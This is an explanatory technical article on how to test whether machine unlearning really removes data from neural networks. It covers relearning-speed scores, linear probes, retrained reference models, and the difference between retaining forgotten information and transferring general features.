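# Relearning speed and linear probes as tests for what remains after machine unlearning

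## What the tests ask, and the models they compare

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a machine-learning model after training. The first motive was privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which let people demand that a company erase their data. In their survey *Machine Unlearning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out that deleting records from a database achieves little if a model trained on them still holds the patterns it learned from them. Engineers also use unlearning to remove the effects of mislabelled, outdated or deliberately poisoned data.

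Discarding the model and training a new one without the data is certain to work, but it is slow. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) took about 155 minutes to retrain a small image classifier, while twelve faster methods took between 1.5 and 6.5 minutes each. For a larger network and five classes of the ImageNet collection, retraining took 44 hours. The faster methods, called approximate unlearning, start from the existing weights (the numbers set during training) and adjust them. Some change the weights to raise the error on the unwanted examples. Others continue training, either with random labels on those examples or on the remaining data alone. For deep networks, most of these methods come without a guarantee, so the results need checking.

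Relearning and probing tests check whether an unlearned model retains traces of the forgotten material that its ordinary answers do not show. A relearning test trains the model briefly on that material and measures how fast the lost performance returns. A probing test trains a linear classifier on the model's internal features to see whether the forgotten label can still be read from them. The meaning of a positive result in either test depends heavily on which model is used for comparison.

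### The data and the three models

The *forget set* consists of the training examples whose influence unlearning should remove, and the *retain set* is the rest of the training data. In *class forgetting*, the forget set contains all training examples of a class, such as every dog picture. In *example forgetting*, it contains selected examples, while others of the same class stay in the retain set, such as a hundred dog pictures when thousands of others are kept.

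Every test involves three models. The *original model* is trained on the forget set and the retain set together. The *unlearned model* is the original model after an approximate method has changed it. The *retrained model* is trained from scratch on the retain set only, with the same architecture and training recipe as the original. Since the original and retrained models differ only in their training data, any systematic difference between them must come from the forget set. A perfect unlearning method would produce a model indistinguishable from a retrained one.

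### Zero accuracy with every feature in place

A low count of correct answers on the forget set proves little about what an unlearned model retains, even though counting them is the obvious check. A small example shows why.

An image classifier has two parts. The *encoder* turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The *head*, often a single linear layer, turns those features into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The weights of a linear head form a table with one row per class. To get the score for "dog", the network multiplies each feature by the matching number in the dog row and adds up the results.

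Deleting the dog row removes the network's score for "dog", so it can never give that answer and its accuracy on dogs is zero. The encoder still turns a picture of a dog into the same features as before, and if those features were well separated from the features of cats and horses, they still are. Putting the row back restores the original model.

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, ran this as a baseline under the name "hiding". (Their appendix describes the step as overwriting the row with random numbers, which had the same effect on the answers.) They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tried both kinds of forgetting. Their error rates, in percent:

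| What the model had to forget | Measured on | Original | Retrained | Row deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One whole class | Forget set | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| One whole class | Test set | 14.4 | 21.1 | 21.0 |
| 100 images of one class | Forget set | 0.0 | 19.3 | 100 |
| 100 images of one class | Test set | 14.4 | 14.6 | 21.0 |

When a whole class is to be forgotten, the network with one row of numbers deleted and the retrained network are practically identical on both measures, so the deletion is perfect unlearning if judged by error rates alone. The test error rises to 21% in both networks because the test set still contains the missing class, and every image of it now counts as a mistake.

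More elaborate checks of the outputs may not reveal that a model's encoder is unchanged. Jeon and colleagues froze the encoder of a CIFAR-10 network and retrained only the head, in 6.2 seconds, to copy the original model's scores with the forgotten class masked out. Of the six methods they compared, this one did best against membership inference, an attack that tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. It came second on closeness of output probabilities to the retrained model. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, found much the same after restricting a range of published methods to the last layer. With a method that raises the error on the forget set while protecting the rest, the restricted version got 0% accuracy on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class and 93.1% on the other nine. The full version, which could change every layer,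 got 0% and 92.9%.

These demonstrations use edits designed or confined to be superficial, so they do not prove that every method works that way, but they do show that output scores cannot distinguish a superficial edit from a deep one. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, state as a theorem that an unlearned model can match the retrained model's outputs on every training example while its features are distributed differently. For example, stretching the features in some direction and letting the head undo the stretch leaves every output unchanged. But the stretched features contain nothing that the unstretched ones lacked, so a mismatch in features is not by itself a sign that anything about the forget set survives.

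### Why the target is not total failure

In the test in the third row of the table, Golatkar and colleagues tried to make a network forget 100 images while keeping the rest of their class in the data. A network trained without those images misclassifies 19.3% of them, give or take 4.5 points across three runs. It classifies the rest correctly because it learned the class from other images. The 100 images are as new to this network as ordinary test images, on which its error is similar, at 14.6%.

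A network that gets all 100 photographs wrong therefore misses the target by about 80 points. This probably makes things worse, because nobody would expect a competent classifier to fail on 100 ordinary photographs, and the failure itself points to the images somebody wanted removed. Golatkar and colleagues call this the Streisand effect. They saw a form of it when they trained on random labels: the network's confidence on the forgotten images fell to chance level, unlike a retrained network's.

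*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines the target of unlearning counterfactually, as the *additional* knowledge that a model has only because it trained on the forget set. The model may keep whatever it would have learned from the retain set anyway. If it would have classified an example correctly without ever training on it, there may be almost nothing to remove, and leaving the model unchanged can be the right choice.

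They also warn that the word "unlearning" covers two different goals, each with its own reference model. A hospital that deletes one patient's scans wants a model trained without those scans. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous skill, but has only some examples of it, wants a model trained without any examples of the skill, including those missing from the forget set. In class forgetting, the two reference models are the same because the forget set contains every example of the class. In other cases, testers have to say which reference model they mean.

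Another limit of the retrained model as a reference is that training twice on the same data with different random seeds gives different weights, so there are many possible retrained models. Yong and colleagues therefore trained ten. On a scale where 1 means matching features, pairs of retrained models scored between 0.78 and 0.84 on the forgotten class, so an unlearned model at 0.80 would have been within the normal range. Three methods that had brought accuracy on the class to zero scored 0.60, 0.52 and 0.09. Yong and colleagues note that comparing an unlearned model with the original shows only how much the method changed the network, while comparing it with the retrained models shows whether the change resembles the effect of leaving out the data. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) reports a similar difference between accuracy and features in larger experiments, where the unlearned models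 approached the retrained one in accuracy but kept features closer to the original's.

A more basic objection concerns models trained in stages, as large language models are. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the same four datasets in four different orders, applied identical unlearning to each, and found that the results diverged within a few steps. They also proved, for a simplified linear model, that gradient ascent on the forget set (which raises the error there step by step) drives two such models further and further apart, so they cannot both reach the same retrained reference. Their argument covers methods that compute gradients on the forget set alone, not those that also use retained data. It is a reason to doubt that certain methods can reach the target, and to match the order of training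 when building a reference, but it hardly makes the comparison useless.

Nobody can afford to do this retraining for the largest models. *Position* (2026), a paper on the use of the word "unlearning" for language models, argues that the goal stays the same even when it is expensive to check. The paper says that researchers without a retrained model should either name and defend a substitute or make a weaker claim, such as that the model no longer discloses the material.

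### Readout functions

Golatkar and colleagues (2019) gave these ideas a mathematical form. Let $w$ stand for all the weights of a trained network. A *readout function* $f(w)$ is any measurement computed from the weights: an error rate, the network's confidence on some image, or something far more elaborate. Let $S(w)$ be the weights after unlearning, $D$ the full training data and $D_r$ the retain set. Unlearning succeeds with respect to the readout $f$ when

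$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(f(S(w)) \mid D)\;\|\;P(f(S_0(w)) \mid D_r)\big) = 0.$$

The first $P$ is the distribution of measurements from training on all the data many times with different random seeds and unlearning each time. The second is the distribution from training on the retain set only. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over draws from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, and it is zero exactly when the distributions are the same. The formula requires that somebody who sees only the measurement can do no better than guess whether the forget set was ever in the training data.

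The symbol $S_0$ stands for any processing of the retrained weights that does not use the forget set. Often it does nothing, or adds the same random noise that the unlearning method adds. Without this restriction, $S_0$ could train a new network on all the data, and an "unlearning" method that changed nothing would pass. Replacing every network with the same fixed list of numbers would also satisfy the formula, but it would ruin the model. The paper therefore also requires low error on the retain set.

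A tester rarely knows which readout an attacker will choose. The paper's first lemma addresses this:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(f(S(w)) \mid D)\,\|\,P(f(S_0(w)) \mid D_r)\big) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w) \mid D)\,\|\,P(S_0(w) \mid D_r)\big).$$

The right side compares the distributions of the weights themselves. By the lemma, no readout can separate the unlearned from the retrained networks better than the full weights do. The proof groups all possible weight settings by the reading they give. A reading identifies the group but not the setting within it, and merging outcomes in this way can reduce the difference between two distributions but never increase it. So if the weights match in distribution, the right side is zero, and no readout, including any not yet invented, can distinguish the unlearned networks from the retrained ones.

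The reverse inequality does not hold. If the readout is accuracy on dogs, networks with a deleted dog row and networks retrained without dogs both always score zero, so the left side is zero. But their weights are quite different, so the right side can be arbitrarily large.

In practice nobody establishes the right-hand side for a deep network. A common relaxation, which Triantafillou and colleagues set out, lets the two distributions of weights differ by a small factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ plus a small slack $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and no slack, no outcome may be more than about 11% more likely under one procedure than under the other. Even that is hard to verify across millions of weights. Golatkar and colleagues could compute an upper limit on the divergence for their own methods, but for a forgotten CIFAR-10 class it was several hundred thousand nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits),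 far above zero. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) add in *Forgetting Outside the Box* that matching weights may be unnecessary, because vast numbers of weight settings give a deep network the same outputs. The remaining option is to choose a few readouts and check whether the unlearned model's values fall within the range that retrained models produce.

### Relearning time and probe accuracy as readouts

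Both tests fit this frame. *Relearning time* is the number of training steps or epochs (passes through the data) a model needs to reach a set performance on the forget set. Once the tester has fixed the data, the learning rate and the threshold, it depends only on the starting weights and chance. Golatkar and colleagues listed it among their readouts in 2019. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on a model's frozen features. Its accuracy on the forgotten class depends on the encoder's weights, not on the old head.

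Deleting the dog row shows what linear probes and relearning add to the error-rate test. The resulting model passes that test, but its encoder is unchanged, so a probe on its features would score exactly the same as a probe on the original model's features. Relearning would only have to rebuild one row.

However, a model that passes one test may still fail the other, or a readout devised later. A linear probe cannot detect what only a curved boundary would separate, and a probe on the last features does not examine earlier layers. Relearning can be slow merely because unlearning left the network hard to train. The lemma gives a guarantee only when the weights have been matched, and finding no difference on two readouts does not show that they have been.

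*Residual information* is what one can extract about the forget set from the unlearned model beyond what one could extract from a retrained model. Interpreting a failed test therefore requires comparing the two models' scores. The original model classifies all of the 100 CIFAR-10 images correctly and a retrained model about 81% of them, so only about 19 points of the original's accuracy come from training on those images. An unlearned model at 90% would have an excess of about 9 points. One at 50% would reveal less about the images than a model that never trained on them, which Jeon and colleagues call *over-unlearning*.

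The same subtraction applies to relearning times and probe accuracies, where the retrained model's result can account for much of the score. Features that a network learns from cats, horses and trucks are also useful for pictures of dogs, which is known as *transfer*. Gao and colleagues trained a probe on a CIFAR-10 network that had never trained on one of the classes, and the probe still recognised 77% of that class, compared with 94% for the original model. Good features should also make a class quick to learn for the first time. A model can therefore do well on either test without having kept anything from the forget set, so a raw score does not distinguish transfer from retention.

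## Measuring how fast a model relearns

Testing memory by relearning is much older than neural networks. In experiments published in 1885, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then learned the same lists again. The second round took less time than the first, even when he could no longer recite the list. He called the time saved, as a share of the original learning time, the *savings*. It came to about a third after a day and a fifth after a month.

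A relearning test on a neural network is similar, but it compares the unlearned model's relearning with a retrained model's first attempt, whereas Ebbinghaus compared his second attempt with his own first.

### The procedure

1. Copy the unlearned model, so that the test leaves the model itself unchanged. If unlearning deleted an output row, put in a new one filled with random numbers.
2. Fix the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), the learning rate (which scales the changes), the batch size and the order of the examples.
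3. Train the copy on the forget set, and after every step or epoch record its accuracy there, or its loss (the error measure that training lowers).
4. Stop when the loss or accuracy reaches a threshold chosen in advance, and note how long that took.
5. Repeat with the original model and with several retrained models, under identical settings.

The original and retrained models are reference points for judging how fast an unlearned model relearns. If the threshold is the original model's performance, the original needs no training steps. The retrained models show how long a network takes to learn the material when it has never trained on it.

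When the forget set is a whole class, such as every dog picture, all its labels are the same, so a network retrained on that set alone can reach zero loss by predicting "dog" for every input. Mixing the retained classes back in removes this shortcut, because the network must then distinguish dogs from other classes, such as cats. The two versions of the test can give quite different relearning times.

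### The first test on unlearned networks

Golatkar and colleagues brought the relearning test to unlearned networks in 2019. They used CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10, their own collection of small photographs of ten celebrities, with at least 500 of each. They mainly tested All-CNN, a small convolutional network, and repeated the work on a slimmed-down version of the deeper ResNet-18. The forget set was either all of class 5, which is dogs in CIFAR-10, or 100 images from that class. Each network trained first on a related collection with a hundred classes and then on the ten classes. The retrained reference network had the same first stage but trained without the forget set in the second.

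To measure relearning, they trained each network for up to 50 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.01 and noted the first epoch in which the loss fell below a fixed threshold, which they do not state. According to the main text, the network relearned the forgotten data, but according to the appendix, it trained on the full dataset. Training on the full dataset would prevent the shortcut described above.

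Two of the methods Golatkar and colleagues tested looked good on error rates. One, called negative gradient, continues training on all the data but reverses the weight changes for the forget set to raise the error there. The other gives the forget set random labels. After ten epochs of negative gradient, the CIFAR-10 network got every image of the forgotten class wrong and had a test error of 20.2%, almost the same as the retrained network. With random labels, the error was 88.1% on the forgotten class and 20.7% on the test set. Yet both networks relearned the class much faster than the retrained one, and Golatkar and colleagues concluded that the methods had removed little information from the weights.

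The relearning test was less informative when the forget set was 100 CIFAR-10 images. Both methods left the error on those images at 0%, compared with 19.3% for the retrained network, so the error rate alone showed that the methods had failed.

Golatkar and colleagues' own two methods add noise to the weights, with more noise where it does less harm to performance on the retained data. The resulting networks took longer to relearn, with times closer to the retrained network's. But their training errors on the nine retained CIFAR-10 classes were 2.6% and 2.3%, while every other network in the comparison had zero, so some of the delay may come from general damage.

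### Three scores for one curve

The simplest score is the relearning time itself. Let $\theta_t$ be the weights after $t$ steps of relearning, starting from model $M$, and let $L(\theta_t)$ be the loss on the forget set. For a threshold $c$,

$$\tau_c(M) = \min\{\,t : L(\theta_t) \le c\,\}.$$

This number means little without a reference, because it depends on the network and the data as much as on the unlearning. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, added a second difficulty. Some of their unlearned models regained much of the lost accuracy within a few steps but then took very long to reach the original level, so a threshold set at that level made them look slow. They proposed stopping a little earlier and dividing by the retrained model's time, and called the result the *Anamnesis Index*:

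$$\mathrm{AIN} = \frac{rt(M_u, M_{orig}, \alpha)}{rt(M_s, M_{orig}, \alpha)}.$$

Here $rt$ is the number of mini-batches a model needs to come within $\alpha$ per cent of the original model's accuracy on the forgotten classes. $M_u$ is the unlearned model and $M_s$ is the retrained one. Chundawat and colleagues suggest setting the margin $\alpha$ to 5–10%. They expect a wider margin to push every score towards 1 and a much narrower one to make the scores unstable. One minus the index corresponds to Ebbinghaus's savings, with the retrained model's time standing in for the time taken to learn the material first.

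An index near 1 is the goal. A value far below 1 suggests that information about the class remains, perhaps because unlearning changed little outside the last layers. A value far above 1 suggests that the method moved the weights so far that the change itself is detectable.

One method in their experiments trains a fresh network to imitate the original on artificial images, after filtering out any image to which the original gives a noticeable probability of belonging to the forgotten class. With All-CNN and one forgotten CIFAR-10 class, this network scored 0.81. A cruder method, which fine-tunes the original on artificial noise, scored 0.11, meaning that the resulting network regained the forgotten class in about a ninth of the retrained model's time. It did so despite being badly damaged, with an accuracy of only 20% on the nine retained classes, so damage does not always slow relearning.

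The index was unreliable for other networks. On CIFAR-10 it reached 211 and 212 for the imitation method, because the retrained model hit the target within one epoch, making the denominator as small as it could be. A less obvious error occurred on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The noise method left a small network that still recognised 99.4% of images of the digit it was meant to forget, yet its index was exactly 1, the value for perfect unlearning. This is probably because both relearning times were one epoch, the shortest the test could record.

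Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, drop the threshold and use the whole curve. Their score adds up the error that remains at each point of relearning, above the lowest error that training can reach:

$$\mathrm{RCD}^K = \sum_{t=0}^{K} \big[\Phi(\theta_t) - \Phi(\theta^{*})\big].$$

$\Phi$ is the loss or the error rate on the forget set, $\theta^{*}$ the weights at the end of successful training, and $K$ the number of steps or epochs measured. The full definition is an integral over unlimited time. The score is near zero if the model relearns immediately and large if it keeps performing poorly on the forget set for a long time.

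In their image-classification tests, Tran and Woo had each model relearn for 100 epochs and added up its error rates after each epoch. In the comparison they plotted beside the relearning curves, the retrained model scored 44.91, or an average error of about 45%. The random-label method scored 30.82. SCRUB, which pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original model's, scored 8.37, and plain fine-tuning on the retain set scored 4.32. Models with higher scores regained accuracy more slowly.

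The sum includes the error at the start, so a model can score low because unlearning left its error low. When the forget set was a random 30% of the Tiny ImageNet photo collection, a retrained ResNet-50 classified 47% of it correctly before any relearning, and the SCRUB model classified 64% correctly. Part of the difference between their scores therefore comes from their starting accuracy.

### The upper bound on convergence delay

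Tran and Woo also prove a limit on their score when $\Phi$ is the loss and the relearning uses gradient descent:

$$0 \le \mathrm{RCD} \le \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\,\big(L(\theta_0) - L(\theta^{*})\big).$$

The score is at most the product of two factors, the *condition number* and the loss gap. The condition number is the ratio $\lambda_1/\lambda_d$. Near any setting of the weights, the loss curves steeply in some directions and gently in others, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are the largest and smallest of these curvatures. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the steepest direction, so it makes slow progress along the flattest. The loss gap is the unlearned model's loss on the forget set minus the lowest possible loss. With a condition number of 50 and a loss gap of 2, the score cannot exceed 100.

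The proof bounds how much the gap shrinks at each step. With a step size of $1/\lambda_1$, each step lowers the loss by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by $2\lambda_1$. On a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, the squared length of the gradient is at least $2\lambda_d$ times the remaining gap. So each step removes at least a fraction $\lambda_d/\lambda_1$ of the gap. If the condition number never rises during training, the gap after $t$ steps is at most $e^{-t\lambda_d/\lambda_1}$ times the initial gap. Summing this over all $t$ gives the bound.

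The assumptions are strong. The loss must be convex, training must arrive at the same best weights from every starting point, and the condition number must fall throughout. Deep networks have many different solutions, and their loss typically has flat or downward-curving directions, where the ratio is infinite or has no useful meaning. The experiments also depart from the theorem, since they sum error rates instead of losses and use fixed step sizes with random batches. And because it is an upper bound, a model with a huge condition number may still relearn quickly. The formula is probably best taken as an explanation of what can make relearning slow: a high starting loss, or a badly shaped surface around the weights. (Tran and Woo go on to design an unlearning method that raises both.)

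Stopping after $K$ steps omits the tail of the sum. Tran and Woo describe the omitted part as exponentially small in $K$, but in their proof the rate of decay is one over the largest condition number allowed. If that number is 1,000, stopping after 100 steps may omit most of the possible total.

### Two models that change places

The scores can give conflicting results for the same pair of models. The table shows invented error rates on a forget set, in percent, for two unlearned models and a retrained one. The original model's error and the lowest error that relearning can reach are both zero.

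| Epoch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Model B | 100 | 95 | 85 | 60 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Retrained | 100 | 90 | 75 | 50 | 30 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Model A recovers most of its accuracy in one epoch and then stalls, much like the models that troubled Chundawat and colleagues. Model B barely moves for two epochs and then learns everything at once. Their scores are:

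| Score | Model A | Model B | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs to reach 10% error | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Anamnesis Index, 10% margin | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Anamnesis Index, 30% margin | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Convergence delay over these epochs | 2.24 | 3.55 | 3.75 |

With a 10% margin, the Anamnesis Index makes B look suspicious, while A seems to have forgotten more than a model that never trained on the data. The convergence delay reverses this, placing B close to the retrained model and A far below it. Widening the margin to 30% also reverses the Anamnesis Index. Neither result is wrong, because the index with a 10% margin measures nearly complete recovery, while the convergence delay gives most weight to the early epochs. Somebody worried about an attacker with time for only a few steps should care more about A. Publishing the whole curve lets readers calculate whichever score they need.

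### How the settings decide the result

The choice of threshold can decide whether the test finds any difference at all. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, first stopped relearning when the loss on the forget set fell to the original model's level. Most methods got there within one epoch, so no two could be told apart. They then picked a lower threshold by hand, low enough to spread the results out. These are the relearning times they report for some of the methods, in epochs:

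| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 25 | 17 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 17 | 14 | 7 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 21 | 17 | 9 |
| Noise added to the weights | 21 | 14 | 9 |
| Certified unlearning | 24 | 25 | 9 |

(SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. The certified method estimates the retrained weights in a single step and then adds noise.)

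The first threshold probably failed because all the models started close to it and had little to recover. Zhang and colleagues had their models unlearn examples whose classes stayed in the data. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model scored 82.7 out of 100 on the forget set, against 88.0 for the original. The gap was less than two points on the other two datasets.

The problem with the second threshold is that it is lower than any loss the original model reached on these examples, so the models must learn them better than the original did. Some of the measured time is therefore spent on new memorising, which has little to do with traces of what the original model learned. Choosing the threshold after seeing which values separate the methods also makes it easier to find a difference that another reasonable threshold would not show.

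Zhang and colleagues treat a longer relearning time as better removal. By that measure, certified unlearning does best on CIFAR-10, taking 25 epochs compared with 17 for the retrained model. By closeness to the retrained model, gradient ascent does best on CIFAR-10, with exactly the same relearning time, and certified unlearning does worst, taking 1.47 times as long. On MNIST, certified unlearning is the closest, at 0.96 times the retrained model's relearning time.

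The learning rate also affects the scores. Tran and Woo repeated their measurements with learning rates of 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000001. With randomly chosen forget sets, lower rates raised the scores slightly and mostly preserved the ranking. With whole classes, the scores moved closer together as the rate fell, and at the lowest rate they were nearly indistinguishable. One would expect this when no model has time to relearn much, because every curve stays near its starting error and the sum reflects little else. A large learning rate can bring every model to the threshold in the first epoch, or prevent training from converging.

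Changing the optimiser can reverse a result. Tran and Woo's unlearning method includes a step that adds noise to the weights to slow relearning by gradient descent. They applied it to Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text, to remove its ability to produce nudity. Stable Diffusion does not train well with plain gradient descent, so they ran the relearning with Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Under Adam, the versions with noise relearned faster. With noise, the delay fell from 538.0 to 524.1 for one existing method and from 530.4 to 525.4 for another. These differences are small, and Tran and Woo conclude that all the versions were about equally easy to retrain. An attacker can choose the optimiser, so a delay under only one optimiser offers little protection.

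The number of weight updates in an epoch depends on how many images are used for relearning. With batches of 128, an epoch on 100 images is a single update. An epoch on half of Tiny ImageNet is about 390 updates, and so is an epoch on all of CIFAR-10, even if only 100 of its images are in the forget set. A relearning time of "three epochs" can therefore mean three updates or more than a thousand. Updates are a better unit for comparing experiments, provided the batch size is stated. Counting them also avoids the rounding that gave a perfect Anamnesis Index to a model that had not forgotten.

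Seconds are a poor unit for measuring relearning time because they depend on the hardware and on what else it is running. Tran and Woo describe earlier relearning measures as counts of seconds, but Golatkar and colleagues counted epochs, and the Anamnesis Index is defined in mini-batches.

Chance also affects relearning times. Zhang and colleagues used three seeds and reported a spread for their accuracy figures, but only a single number for each relearning time. On SVHN, every method took between seven and nine epochs. Without knowing how much relearning time varies among retrained models, we can't tell whether a two-epoch difference is real or due to chance.

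With few retrained models for comparison, an unlearned model can easily relearn fastest by chance. If unlearning worked perfectly, the unlearned model would be just like one more retrained model. Barring ties, it and each of $m$ retrained models would be equally likely to relearn fastest, so it would come first with probability $1/(m+1)$. That is 25% with three retrained models, about 9% with ten, and 5% with nineteen. A single retrained model cannot support a claim that the unlearned model relearns unusually fast unless the gap is very large, or it is known from elsewhere how much relearning speed varies among retrained models.

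### A language model with a retrained reference

Retraining a whole language model is expensive, so researchers can test unlearning on something the model learned only in a short, late stage of training, and repeat just that stage. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset for this purpose, with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Since these authors do not exist, a model cannot have learned their biographies anywhere else.

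Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 on these data and then tried to remove 400 of the 4,000 answers (the forget set). Their retrained model is Llama 2 fine-tuned on the remaining 3,600. Their method, DareU, trains a classifier to predict which part of the data an answer came from, and rewards the language model for answers that the classifier does not trace to the forget set. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model on the 400 answers again and plotted its progress.

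Progress was measured with ROUGE, which scores the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. A model can score well above zero without knowing anything about the invented writer it is asked about. For example, when asked which of one writer's books shows the influence of his father, a radiologist, the retrained model repeated most of the question in a fluent sentence and made up a title. The retrained model scored 0.381 across the forget set.

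Lu and colleagues report that models unlearned by three common methods recovered rapidly, that DareU recovered more slowly, and that the retrained model was the slowest. But they plotted each model's *gain* from its own starting point, and the starting points were far apart:

| Model | ROUGE before relearning | Gain needed to match the original (0.908) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.381 | 0.527 |
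| DareU | 0.407 | 0.501 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.286 | 0.622 |
| Trained to answer "I don't know" | 0.028 | 0.880 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.908 |

(Negative preference optimisation is a gentler relative of gradient ascent.)

After gradient ascent, all of the model's answers were gibberish. Its first 0.38 of gain only brings it to the retrained model's starting score, and much of that gain could come from learning to write sentences again. The model trained to say "I don't know" can likewise gain a lot just by starting to answer. Steep curves for these two models are therefore weak evidence that they kept facts about the invented authors. Plotting the scores themselves, and timing each model from when it passes 0.381, would be fairer.

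Comparing DareU with the retrained model avoids this problem because they started within 0.03 of each other. DareU still gained faster, so its weights made the 400 answers easier to learn than the weights of a model that had never trained on them.

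## Why fast relearning has two possible causes

An unlearned model may relearn the forget set quickly because its weights still hold information it learned from that set (*retention*), or because its general features help it learn any similar data quickly (*transfer*).

The usual argument for the relearning test does not distinguish retention from transfer. Tran and Woo justify convergence delay, their measure of relearning speed, by analogy with transfer learning, in which a network pretrained on related data learns a new task faster than a randomly initialized one, even when both start with similar accuracy. They infer that the speed of fine-tuning on a dataset measures how much that dataset influenced the weights. But the pretrained network in the analogy has never trained on the new task's data, so its advantage comes entirely from other data. The analogy therefore supports transfer at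 least as well as retention.

Transfer can have a large effect. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) froze a network's encoder and retrained its head to recognise a forgotten class without any real images. They generated random feature vectors, picked the ones the head classified with the least certainty, and labelled them as the forgotten class. Networks retrained without the class started at 0% on it and reached an average of 32.7% for CIFAR-10 and 46.7% for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. These networks had not been trained on the class, so they could not have been recovering it. A network that had unlearned a CIFAR-10 class by fine-tuning on the retain set reached 32.0%, about the same as the retrained networks, so that score isn't evidence of a leak.

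### Two ways to start near a solution

A network learns quickly when it starts near weights that solve the task, and an unlearned network can be near such weights for two reasons.

One possible cause is that training on the retain set gave the unlearned model transferable features, an advantage that a retrained model shares. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-100 with and without 20 of its classes. They then froze each encoder and trained a new head to classify 102 kinds of flower. Accuracy was 90.3% with the retrained encoder and 89.7% with the original, so leaving out a fifth of the data did not make the features less useful for the new task.

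The other possible cause of fast relearning is that the network never moved far from the original weights. Approximate unlearning starts from those weights, which fit the forget set because the original model trained on it. This closeness is itself an influence of the forget set, not just a convenient starting point for relearning, because training leaves its effects only in the weights and there is no reason to expect a model retrained without the forget set to end up near the original ones.

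Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, separated the two kinds of nearness by experiment. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens (pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean, and another model of the same design on the English alone. Korean was the forget set, so the English-only model was the retrained reference. They then trained two more networks to copy the reference's output probabilities in both languages, starting one from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both copies matched the reference's outputs almost exactly.

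Then all three trained on Korean for 500 steps. The copy that had started from the bilingual weights learned it much faster than the reference, while the copy that had started from random weights learned it at roughly the reference's speed. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern at every learning rate they tried, and also when the forget set was multiplication and division. All three models had learned English and began with practically the same outputs in Korean, so neither English features nor different starting outputs explain the gap. This is strong evidence for retention, but the bilingual copy had also trained on more text in total, which may have made it a faster learner in general. Testing all three on a language none of them had trained on would show whether it had.

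Approximate methods probably leave networks near their original weights because a network's answers change much sooner than its internal features. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured this delay with an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in six interchangeable ways. They trained small transformers on the whole grammar, then on sequences that used only three of the six. In the networks' output, the deleted expansions soon fell from half of all cases to almost none. But for orders of magnitude more training steps, a deleted expansion in the input still produced nearly the same internal features as a kept one. The networks must have learned this equivalence from the deleted data, because the grammar assigns expansions at random and the equivalence can't be inferred from the kept ones alone.

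In these experiments the time until the answers changed was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until the features changed was inversely proportional to its square. At a tenth of the learning rate, the answers take ten times as long to change and the features a hundred times as long. An unlearning run that stops as soon as the answers look right therefore tends to leave the features intact, especially at a low learning rate.

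### The ambiguity in a model simple enough to solve

When a network's weights change slightly, its outputs change almost in proportion. A *linearised* model treats this relationship as exactly proportional. Golatkar and colleagues based their 2020 unlearning method on this approximation, on the grounds that fine-tuning moves a pretrained network's weights only a little. The approximation also gives a formula for relearning time.

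Suppose the network gives one number for each example in the forget set. Let $e$ be the list of errors (output minus target), and let $J$ be a table whose row $i$ holds the rates at which output $i$ changes with each weight. The squared loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\|e\|^2$. *Gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes the weights at the rate $-\eta J^{\top} e$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Multiplying by $J$ turns the change in the weights into the change in the outputs:

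$$\frac{de}{dt} = -\eta\, J J^{\top} e = -\eta K e.$$

The *kernel matrix* is $K = JJ^{\top}$. Its entry $K_{ij}$ measures how much correcting the output for example $i$ changes the output for example $j$. When only a linear head trains on a frozen encoder, $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the two examples' features.

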